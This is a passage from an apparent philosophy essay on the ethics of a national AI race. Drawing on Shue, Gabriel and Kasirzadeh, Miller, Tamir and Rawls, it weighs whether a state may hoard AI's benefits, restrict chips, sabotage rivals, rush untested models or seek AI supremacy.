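In the grenade and meteor cases, the bystander will certainly die. The AI race mostly exposes people to harm that may never happen, which is harder to classify. If a man fires a gun over a village and hits nobody, no villager is worse off afterward, yet most of us think he wronged them. But a woman who drives to work also creates a small chance of killing someone, and hardly anyone thinks she should stay at home. We therefore have to count some risks as harms and not others, since counting all of them would make ordinary life impossible and counting none would permit the shooting.

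The two risks differ in more than size. Most people who walk beside roads also use them and can vote for the politicians who set speed limits, and insurance pays at least some of those who get hurt. The villagers gain nothing from the shooting and had no chance to object. So a risk is more like a harm when the people exposed to it get little in return and have no say, especially if whoever creates it could easily have reduced it.

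A good reason to protect people doesn't justify every risk taken on their behalf, because the scale of the possible disaster matters as well. Hurka says the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause for war, but that most people think a military defence would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. NATO would not have intended such a war, and it might never have happened.

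Henry Shue's "Exporting Hazards" (1981) discusses a more everyday risk, created when companies move dangerous production to poorer countries with weaker safety rules. Suppose a company opens an asbestos plant in such a country and saves money by leaving out the filters. Its managers don't know which workers will fall ill and wish none of them harm, and symptoms may take years to appear. Shue treats exporting hazards as harming people, not as failing to help them. That seems right about the asbestos plant, since the workers wouldn't need protection from the fibres if the company hadn't put them in the air.

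The company might say that the workers chose the job, that their country needs the wages, and that a competitor would have built the same plant. The workers' choice would count for something if they understood the danger and had other decent jobs to choose from. The need for wages may be a reason to build a plant, but not to leave out the filters. The excuse about the competitor is the weakest, because another company's willingness to do something wrong doesn't make it right.

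### Keeping the benefits at home

A government that wants to win an AI race can keep the benefits for its own citizens, deny its rivals chips, sabotage their projects, or speed up development at home. Keeping the benefits for citizens usually means failing to help foreigners rather than harming them. If American researchers use AI to develop a new treatment and the government reserves it for Americans, a Kenyan patient is no sicker than before.

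It would be different if a hospital in Nairobi had come to depend on an American AI system and the US government cut the hospital off overnight, as its June 2026 order cut off foreign users, because that could injure patients.

Foreigners may have a right to some of AI's benefits even where withholding them injures nobody. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have an opportunity to benefit. By advanced technology they mean inventions that could transform many areas of life and create enormous value, as they expect AI to do. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which would be among those that had to share the benefits.

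The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to help their business. By contrast, after an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying. The Chamberlens didn't make childbirth more dangerous than it had been, but most people will still think they did something seriously wrong. This suggests that withholding a benefit can be wrong even when it isn't a harm.

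Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for their claim:

- People have human rights to such things as health care and education, and technology is often the best available way to provide them.
- Those who control a powerful technology can do an enormous amount of good at a cost that is small by comparison.
- It is unfair that so much depends on where people are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times likelier to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country.
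- Inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have accumulated over centuries, and they rely on the work of many others today.
- The global economy imposes unjust rules on people who can't opt out of it, and those who gain from it should help to put this right.

The argument from shared knowledge is a particular problem for anyone who wants to keep AI's benefits for compatriots. McMahan holds that citizens owe each other a return for what they have contributed. But people in many countries contribute to AI by writing the text it is trained on or mining the minerals for its computers. If contributing gives an American a claim to the benefits, it should give these people one too.

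Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the contribution of a young child or someone on a remote island is less obvious. They answer that nobody could trace every contribution, so the practical way to repay them all is to share the benefits with everyone. This is sensible as a policy, but it doesn't show that each islander has earned a return, so her claim to a share has to rest on need or fairness.

They allow people who contribute more to receive more, and reject only a claim to exclusive benefit. The larger share rewards contribution, not nationality, and a retired dentist in Ohio may have done no more for AI than one in Lisbon. Their view still lets a government favour its citizens with some of the gains, as long as everyone else gets something significant. They leave open how everyone else should benefit. Governments and companies could offer cheap or free access, or pay into a fund that shares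 out the profits. Where knowledge is too dangerous to publish, people could instead benefit from services that use it.

So PRIORITY can often justify keeping some of the benefits at home, but keeping all of them is closer to withholding something owed to foreigners. Their claim to benefit doesn't rule out AI supremacy, however, because a dominant state could give them free medicine but no say in anything else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish a claim to benefit from a right to help govern the technology, and they mention freedom from domination only as a further argument that supporters could make.

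### Denying rivals chips

A country that restricts chip sales may be withholding a benefit from foreigners, or it may be stopping them from getting that benefit elsewhere. If a baker won't sell me bread, he has usually just failed to help me, and I can try the shop next door. If he also threatens to ruin any other baker who serves me, he is the reason I go hungry. An American rule that covers only American companies resembles the baker's refusal to sell. A rule that stops a Dutch or Taiwanese company from selling to China is more like his threat, because it blocks a source of chips that wasn't America's to withhold.

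People will disagree about whether this counts as harm because the answer depends on what it is compared with. Pogge and Risse disagree about the global economy for much the same reason. A Chinese hospital that can't buy the chips may be much worse off than it would be under open trade, but it is no worse off than if nobody had invented them.

How a buyer would use the chips also matters. A shopkeeper may refuse to sell a knife to a man who is threatening his neighbour, and may ask other shopkeepers to do the same. If China would use the chips to attack people, withholding the chips is a form of defence. This reason is much weaker for chips that would run hospital scanners, and it doesn't apply to countries that threaten nobody.

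People dispute whether chip controls harm foreigners or only withhold a benefit from them. A government can defend narrow controls on military uses even if they count as harm. It would be much harder to defend holding back another country's whole economy to keep its own ahead, because the government would be making foreigners worse off to give its citizens an advantage.

### Sabotaging rival projects

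Sabotage is a harm. If American agents secretly damage a Chinese data centre, they destroy other people's property and may injure someone. On the common view, loyalty to Americans can't justify this. Lazar's exception requires a threat to people's lives or other vital interests, so it wouldn't cover sabotage against a Chinese company that was merely about to build a better model.

A defender of sabotage could appeal to self-defence instead. People responsible for an unjust threat to others can lose their protection against attack, which philosophers call being liable. If a laboratory was about to release a weapon that would kill thousands, its directors might be liable to have their work destroyed. But its cleaners would not be liable to injury, nor would patients in a hospital on the same power line. Sabotage by computer is also hard to confine to its target, as the malicious program that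 spread to English hospitals in 2017 showed.

An appeal to self-defence also makes nationality less important. If the laboratory endangers the world, Brazil has as much reason as the United States to want it stopped, so the case for stopping it doesn't depend on putting Americans first. The same reasoning would let other countries act against an equally dangerous American laboratory. Whether the threat of sabotage could deter countries from racing is a separate, strategic question.

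### Speeding up at everyone's risk

Suppose an American company needs three more months to test a new model, but the government urges it to release the model now to stay ahead of China. Nobody intends to hurt anyone, and probably nothing will go wrong, but if something does, people may die in Brazil as well as in Ohio. This policy is the hardest of the four to classify because it may injure no one, yet could do more damage than the other three together.

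The companies in Shue's article are the closest precedent for the AI race, but their excuses are even weaker when applied to it. Brazilians didn't take jobs at the American laboratory, and their government didn't license it. Brazilians may still benefit from AI, and the more widely its benefits spread, the easier the risk is to justify. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention that developers might owe compensation to the people they expose to such risks. That could work for a limited accident, but people killed in a catastrophe can't be compensated.

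Lazar's argument does little to justify a government's racing to build AI. The woman in his third case moves an existing danger away from her daughter, whereas a government that speeds up risky AI adds to a danger that its own citizens share. Suppose she could stop the meteor only with an untested missile that might blow up the whole town, including her daughter. Her love for her daughter would then be a reason to look for another way. Lazar notes that people can often protect their loved ones best by trying to stop a war, and the same may be true of an AI race.

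A defender of racing can reply that the danger will exist whatever the United States does, because China is racing too. This resembles the excuse about the competitor's asbestos plant. The United States would still add to the danger by racing, just as a second man who fires over the village makes it more dangerous even if the first man won't stop.

Amodei thinks a country with a lead can use it to slow down and make its systems safe. If he is right, the American effort might leave Brazilians facing less risk than they otherwise would, and the policy wouldn't harm them on balance. But this argument appeals to what is best for everyone rather than to special obligations to compatriots, and it works only if the leader actually uses its lead to improve safety, so it can't excuse skipping the tests.

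The government's part in the decision also matters. If it pays a company to rush, it helps create the risk. If it only declines to regulate the company, it still seems to do more than fail to protect people. The American government can inspect a laboratory in California and Brazil can't, so the American government resembles the state in Goodin's example that lets a factory's fumes drift across the border.

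People can reasonably disagree about how likely a catastrophe must be before exposing others to it counts as harming them, even if they agree on how much weight each life should have. But some decisions are clear without an exact threshold. A company that skips a safety test to save a month is like one that leaves out pollution filters to save money. It could easily have reduced the danger, and people who had no say must live with the result.

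## Liberal nationalism and the equal claims of other nations

McMahan doubts that sharing a culture or national character gives people special duties to each other. Liberal nationalists think belonging to the same nation does create such duties, within limits set by individual rights and the equal claims of other nations. They take national loyalty more seriously than Goodin does, so someone who wants America to come first might hope for their support. The best-known defences of the view are *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), by the Israeli political theorist Yael Tamir, and *On Nationality* (1995), by David Miller. Neither book is about AI, but the view matters for any defence of AI supremacy based on national loyalty.

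### Nations and states

A state makes and enforces laws in a territory. A nation is a group of people who think they belong together and want to govern themselves. The Scots, for example, are a nation whose state is the United Kingdom. *David Miller's Nationalism* (Seven 2017) lists five features that Miller thinks nations have. Their members believe they belong together, see themselves as continuing a shared history, make decisions and act as a group, have ties to a particular place, and share a public culture. They need not share a race or a language. Tamir thinks that not every nation needs its own state, because national groups can get recognition and self-respect through other political arrangements.

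This distinction matters for DUTY, which concerns what a state owes its citizens. The British government must protect a Scottish separatist from cyberattacks as well as it protects anyone else in Britain, even if she doesn't feel British. So shared nationality can't be the only basis for DUTY. Miller agrees that citizens also have duties of reciprocity. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Nationalism*, argues that national ties help to explain why people may set up a system of shared benefits and burdens for themselves and exclude outsiders.

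### Trust among strangers

Suppose a retired teacher in Vermont pays taxes that help rebuild houses in Louisiana after a hurricane. She will never meet the owners, and she may never get as much back. If Americans were only partners in a scheme for mutual benefit, she could complain that she was getting poor value. Miller thinks shared nationality makes people willing to help fellow citizens who need it, even without an equal return.

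A common nationality may also help democracy to work. After a close election, nearly half the voters must live for years under a government they opposed. They will accept this more readily if they trust the winners not to ruin them. Citizens of a free country disagree about religion and much else, so they need some other reason to trust each other, and liberal nationalists think a common nationality provides it. *The Case for Liberal Nationalism* (The American Interest, 2020) quotes Tamir, who calls the modern nation-state "a product of the marriage of liberal democratic and nationalist values". In *Why Nationalism* (Tamir 2019), she accepts that populists use nationalism for racist and authoritarian ends, but she wants the left to reclaim it because she thinks democracy at its best depends on it.

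Miller thinks people can't get these benefits if they care only about the benefits. A taxpayer who supports her country only while she benefits will stop when a hurricane hits somebody else's town. People have to value the nation for its own sake, and Miller thinks they are right to, because taking part in a community that has built things over many generations is good for a person.

The argument suggests that national identity makes citizens trust each other more and support more redistribution, but Miller himself describes the research on both as mixed. Liberal nationalists can still make a more modest claim, that many people value their nation and can do so without giving up anyone's basic freedoms. A liberal nation lets immigrants and minorities help change what it means to belong, whereas conservative nationalists treat their inherited identity as having authority over them.

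### From one nation's claim to every nation's

Tamir argues that individuals see protecting their chosen national identity as an important part of their well-being, and that this interest is strong enough to give other people duties. Kenyans and Chinese people have this interest as much as Americans do. Miller reaches a similar conclusion about self-government, writing in *Against Global Egalitarianism* (2005) that "an ethically acceptable nationalism must treat self-determination as a universal value".

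Applied to AI supremacy, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. It is good for people to belong to a nation that governs itself.
2. This gives the American nation a claim to govern itself.
3. It is good for Kenyans, Brazilians and Chinese people in the same way.
4. So their nations have the same claim.
5. A nation doesn't adequately govern itself if another state can override any decision it makes.
6. So a person who defends America's claim by appealing to the good of national self-government can't also claim for America the power to override every other nation.

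A nationalist could reject the third step by saying that the American nation is worth more than others. That would make her a different kind of nationalist, and she would need evidence that a Chinese nationalist couldn't match with evidence for China. If she means that everyone would be better off under American leadership, she has moved to the argument about what is best for the world.

The fifth step is easier to dispute. Miller describes a state that is legally independent but relies for its survival on a neighbour, which uses this dependence to decide what the state does. That neighbour uses its power, but a supreme United States might leave Kenya alone. Miller also says that self-determination comes in degrees and that no nation is entirely free of outside pressure.

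But power can affect people's decisions even if nobody uses it. Suppose Kenya's parliament is debating a tax on foreign AI companies, and everyone knows that the US government could shut down Kenya's banks at no risk to itself. Members of parliament will start asking what the US government would tolerate, even if nobody there has made a threat. Miller thinks that gaps in wealth and military power already limit what weaker nations can do. He would not object to global inequality if we could stop rich countries from turning their wealth into political domination, but he doubts that we can. AI supremacy is already a form of power over other countries, so a state that had it wouldn't need to turn its wealth into such power.

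Miller's most hopeful prospect is a world where several rich states, or groups of states, compete on roughly equal terms and so check each other's power over everyone else. An ordinary lead in AI is compatible with this balance, but supremacy would end it.

The nationalist might instead say that every nation has an equal right to try for supremacy, just as every runner has an equal right to try to win a race. This does treat nations as equals in one respect. But a runner who loses still controls her own life, while a nation that lost this race would no longer fully control its own affairs. Liberal nationalists want every nation to govern itself, which all nations can do at once, and an equal chance to be the only nation that does so is a poor substitute for that.

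### What partiality may discount

In his article on reasonable partiality, Miller develops his distinction between helping and harming by dividing the duty to respect human rights into parts of different strength. The strictest is the duty not to violate anyone's basic rights, which he thinks a government must follow even when breaking it would greatly benefit its citizens. On this view, American officials may not test a risky cyberweapon on a Kenyan hospital's computers, no matter how much American hospitals might learn from the results.

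The duties to provide people with resources and to protect them from third parties are more flexible, and Miller lets governments give extra weight to compatriots when carrying them out. The duty to step in when another government has failed its people is the weakest, and usually comes after social justice at home. If Zambia's government neglected its hospitals' computers, Goodin would say that responsibility for the patients returned to all states, while Miller would ask much less of the United States.

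The Stanford entry gives the example of scarce vaccines. On one view, a government may first vaccinate all its own people who are at serious risk, even if some foreigners are in greater danger, but it should then send vaccine to countries that have none. A government with a scarce defensive AI model could follow the same rule. It could protect American hospitals and power stations first, but it should offer the model to hospitals in Lusaka before less critical American organizations, such as golf clubs.

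Many cases are less clear. The philosopher Gillian Brock, in *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008), complains that Miller doesn't make clear how strong our positive duties to foreigners are relative to our duties to fellow nationals. For instance, how many Zambian hospitals would have to be in danger before they took priority over one American hospital facing a smaller threat? Miller thinks that when fairness in trade or environmental policy conflicts with justice at home, governments can face real dilemmas that no simple rule will settle. This leaves officials a good deal of room to favour Americans, but only in matters where partiality is allowed.

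### The global minimum

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Miller argues that everyone in the world has a right to a minimum that partiality can't override. He explains how to determine this minimum in *Human Rights, Basic Needs, and Scarcity* (Miller 2007). People have a minimally decent life if they can do what human beings do everywhere, such as work, play, learn and raise a family, without unreasonable burdens and without having to give up one for another. For this they need food and water, clothing and shelter, physical security, health care, education, work and leisure, and freedom of movement, conscience and expression.

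Miller thinks that human rights cover only the needs that everyone has, and that people who live in the same society owe each other whatever else they need to live decently there. Everyone needs shelter from the weather, for example, but a fixed home is necessary for a decent life in England and not among nomads. A society can be wrong about what its members need. If its members believe that women can live decently without being allowed to earn money, and women go hungry as a result, women there still have a right to work.

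The minimum therefore doesn't require equality. It allows Americans to have better AI doctors and tutors than Zambians, as long as Zambians can get decent health care and schooling. No one can have a right to a cure that doesn't exist, although Miller thinks the right to health care may require governments to spend some money looking for one.

He is less willing to accept shortages as an excuse, because people usually help cause them. He says a government violates human rights if it lets a famine happen that it could have prevented by storing food. By the same reasoning, if foreign clinics had no AI tools because the leading state had stopped anyone from selling them chips, that state couldn't blame the shortage for the deaths that followed.

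Miller gives each person's own state the first responsibility for securing these rights. If that state does not secure them, outsiders become responsible, according to *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008), a review article on the book. *Social liberal or cosmopolitan?* (Valentini 2009) argues that the kind of duty outsiders have depends on who is to blame. Suppose Mary is destitute. If I robbed her, I owe her help as a matter of justice. I may also owe it as a matter of justice if nobody is to blame and I am particularly well placed to help. But if Anthony robbed her and refuses to pay her back, I have only a weaker, humanitarian duty.

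Valentini finds this hard to reconcile with Miller's claim that meeting basic needs is a matter of justice, since Mary is equally hungry in every case. The difficulty is real, but it matters less for the AI race than for poverty. If the United States pushed its companies to skip safety tests, and one of their systems then cut off a Brazilian city's water, the United States would be in the robber's position. Miller counts physical security as a basic need, so if racing recklessly counts as violating people's rights and not just failing to protect them, the benefit to Americans does not excuse it.

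A supreme state could in principle give everyone on earth the minimum, but it would still fall short of global justice as Miller understands it, which also requires that nobody exploits vulnerable people and that every community has the opportunity to govern itself and pursue social justice.

### Leads for independence, wealth and control

Suppose South Korea feared that a foreign AI system would soon be able to shut down its power grid, and that whoever controlled the system would use it to dictate South Korean policy. Liberal nationalists should support an effort to build AI good enough to prevent this, even if it meant getting ahead of the other country. A nation can govern itself only if others leave it room to make its own choices. The United States has just as good a claim to protect its independence, but a nation can be independent without being able to give other nations orders, as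 long as it can refuse theirs.

The question is harder if AI is certain to make some country supreme, so that a nation can stay independent only by winning. Liberal nationalism then gives Americans and Chinese people the same reason to want to win, and no grounds for favoring either side. Both nations would have reason to seek an agreement that left neither supreme. Miller accepts that some powers may have to move to international bodies so that nations don't take away one another's ability to govern themselves. He was thinking of economic and environmental policy, but the case for moving control over the most dangerous AI seems stronger.

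A nation may also seek an AI lead to become richer, up to a point. Miller rejects global equality of opportunity partly because nations have different priorities, and some will become richer as a result. If Americans invest heavily in AI and prosper, they have done nothing wrong merely because people elsewhere have less. But a rich country can dictate terms to a poor one because it can more easily walk away from a deal. Miller's example is America's refusal to join the Kyoto agreement on climate change, when poorer countries had few ways to make it resume negotiations. He thinks a nation's economic choices become unjust when they leave other nations with almost no choices beyond what they must do to survive. The United States may therefore sell AI to Kenya's hospitals, banks and tax office, but it may not use their dependence on it to force changes to Kenya's laws.

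Prestige is a much weaker reason. People can reasonably take pride in what their country achieves, as Americans did in the moon landings, which made nobody in Brazil less safe. Miller quotes the psychologist Erich Fromm, who thought that people with little to be proud of in their own lives often make up for it by believing their nation is the strongest. Miller points out that this is speculative. But even healthy national pride can't justify endangering other nations' citizens.

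Using a lead to decide how other nations govern themselves conflicts most directly with liberal nationalism, even when the institutions are good ones. Coons and Cotton want American dominance to shape the world on a foundation of democratic values. Liberal nationalists would not object if this means that other countries may choose to copy a successful democracy, but they would object if it means that Washington may use its power to impose a constitution. Miller warns that even well-meaning outsiders are liable to misunderstand what a people wants. The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman add that it is disrespectful to deny self-government to a group that is able and willing to govern itself, as colonial powers did.

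A dictator can't use this argument to protect himself, because it defends a people's right to govern itself. Miller thinks a country without elections can still be self-determining if its rulers follow values that its people widely share and let critics speak without fear, an idea he takes from Rawls. A ruler who jails his critics doesn't meet that standard. A liberal nationalist could therefore support giving those critics AI tools to evade censorship, or using force to stop a massacre, but she should leave the country's people to decide what comes next. Miller (2017), in *Nation and nationalism*, contrasts liberal nationalism with an authoritarian kind that may justify aggression against neighbouring peoples. A nation that forces its institutions on others acts more like the authoritarian kind, even if those institutions are democratic.

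### The cosmopolitan objection

Cosmopolitans, who think that principles of justice apply to the whole world, doubt that these limits have a stable basis. Seven argues that Miller's defence of nationality is inconsistent with his belief in human rights. Miller derives our duties to compatriots from attachments people already have, and he criticises moral theories that start from abstract principles about all human beings. But most Americans have no attachment to people in Lusaka, so the rights of Zambians seem to depend on such a principle. And if an abstract principle can override national loyalty to stop people starving, a cosmopolitan will ask why it can't also do so to make them equal.

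Miller can reply that duties have more than one source. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, he bases the duty to protect foreigners' rights on the basic needs that all people have. Few of us find it strange when a father loves his own daughter more than the girl next door but still thinks it would be wrong to let that girl starve.

Miller stops at a minimum because giving everyone in the world equal opportunities would require a central authority to make or correct every national decision that affected people's prospects, leaving nations little to decide. Since he relies on the value of self-government to limit what rich nations must give away, he can't easily deny that it also counts against one nation's supremacy.

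Some cosmopolitans would set a stricter condition. Kok-Chor Tan, quoted in Miscevic's *Notes to Nationalism* (2020), says that patriots may favour their compatriots only if they also sincerely try to make the world more just and more equal. Miller would not accept equality as the goal. But Valentini points out that many cosmopolitans object to inequality for much the same reason Miller does, because it lets some people and societies control others. Readers therefore don't have to choose between Miller and Tan to conclude that both have reason to oppose AI supremacy.

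A more troubling doubt, which Miller leaves open, is whether the nationalism that philosophers defend is the kind that moves people to act. A voter who cheers when a president promises unchallenged dominance may not be thinking about the equal claims of Kenyans. This doesn't show that liberal nationalism's limits are mistaken, but a government that stirs up national feeling to win support for an AI race may find them harder to keep.

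### Whether a threatened nation can afford limits

Stronger nationalists have the opposite complaint. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical nationalism that puts the nation's claims above a person's other loyalties and makes full sovereignty its lasting aim. Such a nationalist could say that China will not respect anyone's equal standing, so if America does, it will lose the race and then its independence. She could add that liberal nationalists would be helping to destroy the self-government they value.

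Miller has some sympathy with the idea that danger changes what loyalty requires. The novelist E. M. Forster wrote in 1938 that if he had to choose between betraying his country and betraying his friend, he hoped he would have the courage to betray his country. Miller doubts that Forster would have said the same in 1940 about a friend who was passing secrets to the German air force.

The limits set by other nations' equal claims don't stop a nation from defending itself. China's claim to govern itself doesn't include a claim to govern anyone else, so Americans may resist a Chinese attempt to govern them. But they aren't entitled to treat Brazil as an enemy because China is one. If a rival's hostility cancels the limits, it cancels them for both sides. A Chinese nationalist who read the Action Plan's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance could conclude that restraint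 is too dangerous for China as well.

The objection is strongest if China is about to gain supremacy and the United States can prevent this only by gaining it first. The evidence for NECESSITY bears on whether this is true. If it is true, a liberal nationalist could accept American supremacy as the lesser evil, just as a driver may cross a farmer's field to escape a flood. But the driver must leave the field once the road is clear, and the United States would have to give up its supremacy or share control of it as soon as it safely could. The Action Plan, however, aims to "achieve and maintain" dominance.

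## Rawls's Law of Peoples and a commanding lead in AI

Liberal nationalists argue that every nation has value for its members, and that this limits what a government may do for its own people. In *The Law of Peoples*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) reaches similar limits by asking what rules peoples would agree to if none could shape them to its own advantage. His reasoning bears directly on whether one people may seek the power to override all the others, though he doesn't discuss AI.

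### Peoples and states

Rawls writes about peoples rather than states. A liberal people has a reasonably just democratic government under its own control, citizens who feel some sympathy for one another, and a willingness to offer other peoples fair terms and keep to them if the others do. Many theories of international politics describe states as always anxious about their power over each other, and often wanting empire, prestige or a stronger economy than their rivals. Rawls denies governments two powers that states traditionally claimed: to go to war whenever it serves their interests, and to treat people inside their borders as they like.

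Peoples, too, have an interest in protecting their territory, their citizens' safety and their free institutions. They also want other peoples to respect them as equals, and are ready to return that respect. But a people's pride in its history and achievements doesn't depend on being superior to anyone. By this standard, Americans think like members of a people when they want AI to protect hospitals and power stations, and like state officials when they want dominance that nobody can question.

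Rawls calls a nonliberal people decent if it isn't aggressive, honours basic human rights, and consults all the groups in its society, even if it isn't a democracy. His invented example is Kazanistan, a Muslim country that respects members of other faiths. He wants liberal peoples to accept such a country as an equal, partly because contempt causes resentment and makes reform less likely. Outlaw states are willing to go to war to advance their interests, or they violate human rights at home. Burdened societies aren't aggressive, but they lack the political traditions, skills or resources they need to govern themselves well.

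### Choosing rules without knowing who is strong

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their own society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them whether they are rich or poor, talented or not. He called this situation the original position. In the later book he uses it a second time, with one representative for each people. The representatives know that favourable conditions for democracy exist in their countries, but not how large, strong, rich or economically developed those countries are. Representatives of decent peoples go through the same exercise separately. Rawls thinks both groups would accept eight principles, most of them familiar from international law:

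1. Peoples are free and independent, and others must respect this.
2. They keep their treaties and other promises.
3. They are equals, and take part in making the agreements that bind them.
4. They don't intervene in each other's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence, but may not start a war for any other reason.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

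The representatives would still have to debate how to interpret these principles. For example, the fourth can't protect a government that commits grave violations of human rights. But Rawls thinks they would reject any rule that maximised the world's total welfare, since no people would agree to suffer whenever others gained more. They would also reject a world government, which he expects, following Kant, to become either a despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars.

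Writers on AI have used Rawls mainly for other purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked which values developers should build into AI systems when people disagree about morality. He suggested looking for a global overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. A Muslim, a Confucian and a secular liberal may all support human rights, for example, so an AI system that respected those rights wouldn't impose one group's morality on the rest. Gabriel warned that it might be premature to speak of such a consensus on AI, since companies had written the largest share of the 84 ethical codes in one survey, and regions such as Africa and South America were underrepresented. He also suggested that people behind a veil of ignorance might want AI to do most for the worst off.

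In a later essay, Gabriel applied Rawls's ideas about justice within a society to the AI systems that increasingly shape it. These works concern how AI should behave and whom it should benefit. Rawls's representatives of peoples would also have to consider who may use AI to gain power over whom.

### A rule permitting supremacy

Somebody might propose a ninth principle, that any people may seek enough power in AI to override the resistance of all the others. A representative who doesn't know whether she speaks for the United States or Uruguay has to consider that her people might lose, even though the rule may look fair because it treats everyone alike. If a hundred peoples had equal chances and only one could win, her people would have a 99 per cent chance of ending up in another's power. Uruguay's real chances of winning are much lower than 1 per cent and America's are much higher, but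 the veil of ignorance prevents her from using this information.

Gaining supremacy wouldn't make up for the risk. On Rawls's account, a liberal people wants security, freedom and prosperity, and has no wish to rule others. It can have all three without supremacy, as long as no other people has supremacy either. European states long followed a similar rule, which allowed a state to go to war for territory, glory or its other interests. Rawls thinks both liberal and decent peoples would reject that rule.

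The representatives refuse to trade their peoples' independence for greater total welfare, so they would not be persuaded by a defender of supremacy who says that everyone would gain because the winner would cure diseases and keep the peace. They also have reason to doubt that promise. Rawls quotes Winston Churchill's remark that the British Empire's fortunes were "inseparably interwoven with the fortunes of the world" as an example of wishful thinking by powerful politicians.

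A better defence is that peoples can be equals without being equally strong. Rawls accepts this, and expects larger peoples to contribute more to shared organisations and get more out. In *The Law of Peoples* (1993), the essay from which the book grew, he adds that a society of democratic peoples shouldn't depend on a lucky balance of power, because its members would keep the rules out of a sense of justice. He also points out that established democracies have not fought each other since 1800. If he is right, Canada and Kenya would seem to have no reason to fear a supreme but law-abiding America.

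One answer is that Rawls expects peoples to honour fair terms only when they have some assurance that others will too, and a country that could break any agreement without consequences would struggle to give that assurance. Another is that, as Rawls says in the same essay, the United States overturned democracies in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. He blames this on the secrecy of government agencies, the influence of wealthy interests, and a "handy appeal to national security" during the Cold War. The AI race provides the same kind of excuse, and a state with AI supremacy would need less help from soldiers or local allies to act on it.

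The representatives would have no reason to forbid an ordinary lead, in which one people has the best AI companies and exports the most software but others can still refuse its demands. But a ban on seeking supremacy would endanger the peoples who obeyed it if another cheated. Rawls assumes in the second original position that everyone keeps the rules, so he needs a separate account of how to treat those who don't.

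### An outlaw state close to powerful AI

Rawls lets liberal and decent peoples go to war to defend themselves or their allies if they sincerely and reasonably believe that an outlaw state's expansionist policies seriously endanger them. If a state with a record of invading its neighbours were a year away from AI that could disable any other country's defences, its technical progress alone wouldn't meet this condition. Other peoples would also need evidence of what the state meant to do, such as its plans or its recent attacks.

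Rawls suggests several measures short of war that liberal and decent peoples can take against an outlaw state. They can expose its conduct, refuse it economic help and keep it out of cooperative arrangements that would benefit it. Refusing to sell it advanced chips is a natural extension of these measures. Rawls also wants liberal and decent peoples to set up a common forum for deciding such policies, so the United States shouldn't be the only judge of which states are outlaws.

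Rawls's brief remarks on nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to AI. He thinks liberal and decent peoples could ban these weapons among themselves, but need to keep some to hold outlaw states at bay while such states exist. By the same reasoning, they could keep AI strong enough to deter an outlaw state, if deterrence works for AI. This argument supports having enough AI for deterrence rather than a commanding lead, and it allows several peoples to have that much.

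Rawls limits what a people may do even in a just war. He holds an outlaw state's leaders, not its civilians, responsible for the war, so he condemns the firebombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Cutting off a city's water to shut down a laboratory would be wrong for the same reason. He allows an exception in a supreme emergency, which might cover an outlaw state about to gain AI supremacy, but an exception for emergencies can't justify a permanent policy.

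People will disagree about whether China is an outlaw state. Serious human rights violations would make it one on Rawls's definition, but they wouldn't by themselves give other peoples a claim of self-defence, because a government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else. Being a democracy doesn't settle the matter in America's favour either, since Rawls says that a liberal society that makes its citizens fight for wealth or power becomes an outlaw state itself. A technology race isn't a war, so this doesn't make the United States an outlaw, but it does mean that having a good constitution doesn't entitle a country to an empire.

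An outlaw state's threat gives America no claim of self-defence against Kazanistan, any more than against Brazil. If America used its AI to force Kazanistan to hold elections, it would be treating a decent people as an outlaw state, even if Kazanistan's citizens would be better off in a democracy.

But nobody can build AI that can overpower only outlaws. A system that could defeat China's defences could probably defeat Brazil's. Rawls doesn't say what a people should do if defending itself would also give it power over its friends. Several peoples could control the most powerful systems together, though joint control might be slow, and one partner might leak secrets to the enemy. A liberal people could have reason to act alone for a time if those problems would let the outlaw win, but if joint control would work, self-defence gives no one people a reason to insist on sole control.

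Rawls also wants outlaw states to change and eventually join the Society of Peoples, his name for the liberal and decent peoples who follow these rules. If America were permanently supreme, a reformed China could not join as an equal.

### Economic collapse and the duty of assistance

Job losses like those imagined for Zambia's call centres could, on a larger scale, ruin a country that nobody has attacked. If it couldn't pay judges, teachers or police, it might be unable to sustain a just or decent government. It would then be what Rawls calls a burdened society, and his eighth principle would require liberal and decent peoples to help it.

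The duty of assistance aims to make a country able to manage its own affairs and take its place in the Society of Peoples. Once the country can do this, the duty ends, even if the country is still much poorer than those that helped it. Rawls compares this to saving for later generations. Each generation must save enough to establish just institutions, but after that it has no duty to make its descendants richer.

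A fall in income therefore isn't enough to trigger the duty. If AI cut Portugal's income by a third but its courts, elections and police kept working, Portugal wouldn't be a burdened society. Separately, Rawls expects peoples to agree to help each other during famines and, where possible, to meet basic needs in all liberal and decent societies. So the Portuguese could still ask for help if they went hungry, but not merely because Americans had become so much richer.

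Rawls draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who studied four famines in Asia and Africa and found that a fall in food production need not be the main cause. The main failure was that governments didn't get the available food to the people who needed it. Rawls adds that every Western democracy would have mass starvation without schemes to support the unemployed. A collapse caused by AI could look similar, with plenty of goods in the world and millions of people who had lost the wages to buy them. Rawls thinks money is often essential but rarely enough, and in this case donors would have to help the government collect taxes and pay benefits, not just send it food or free software.

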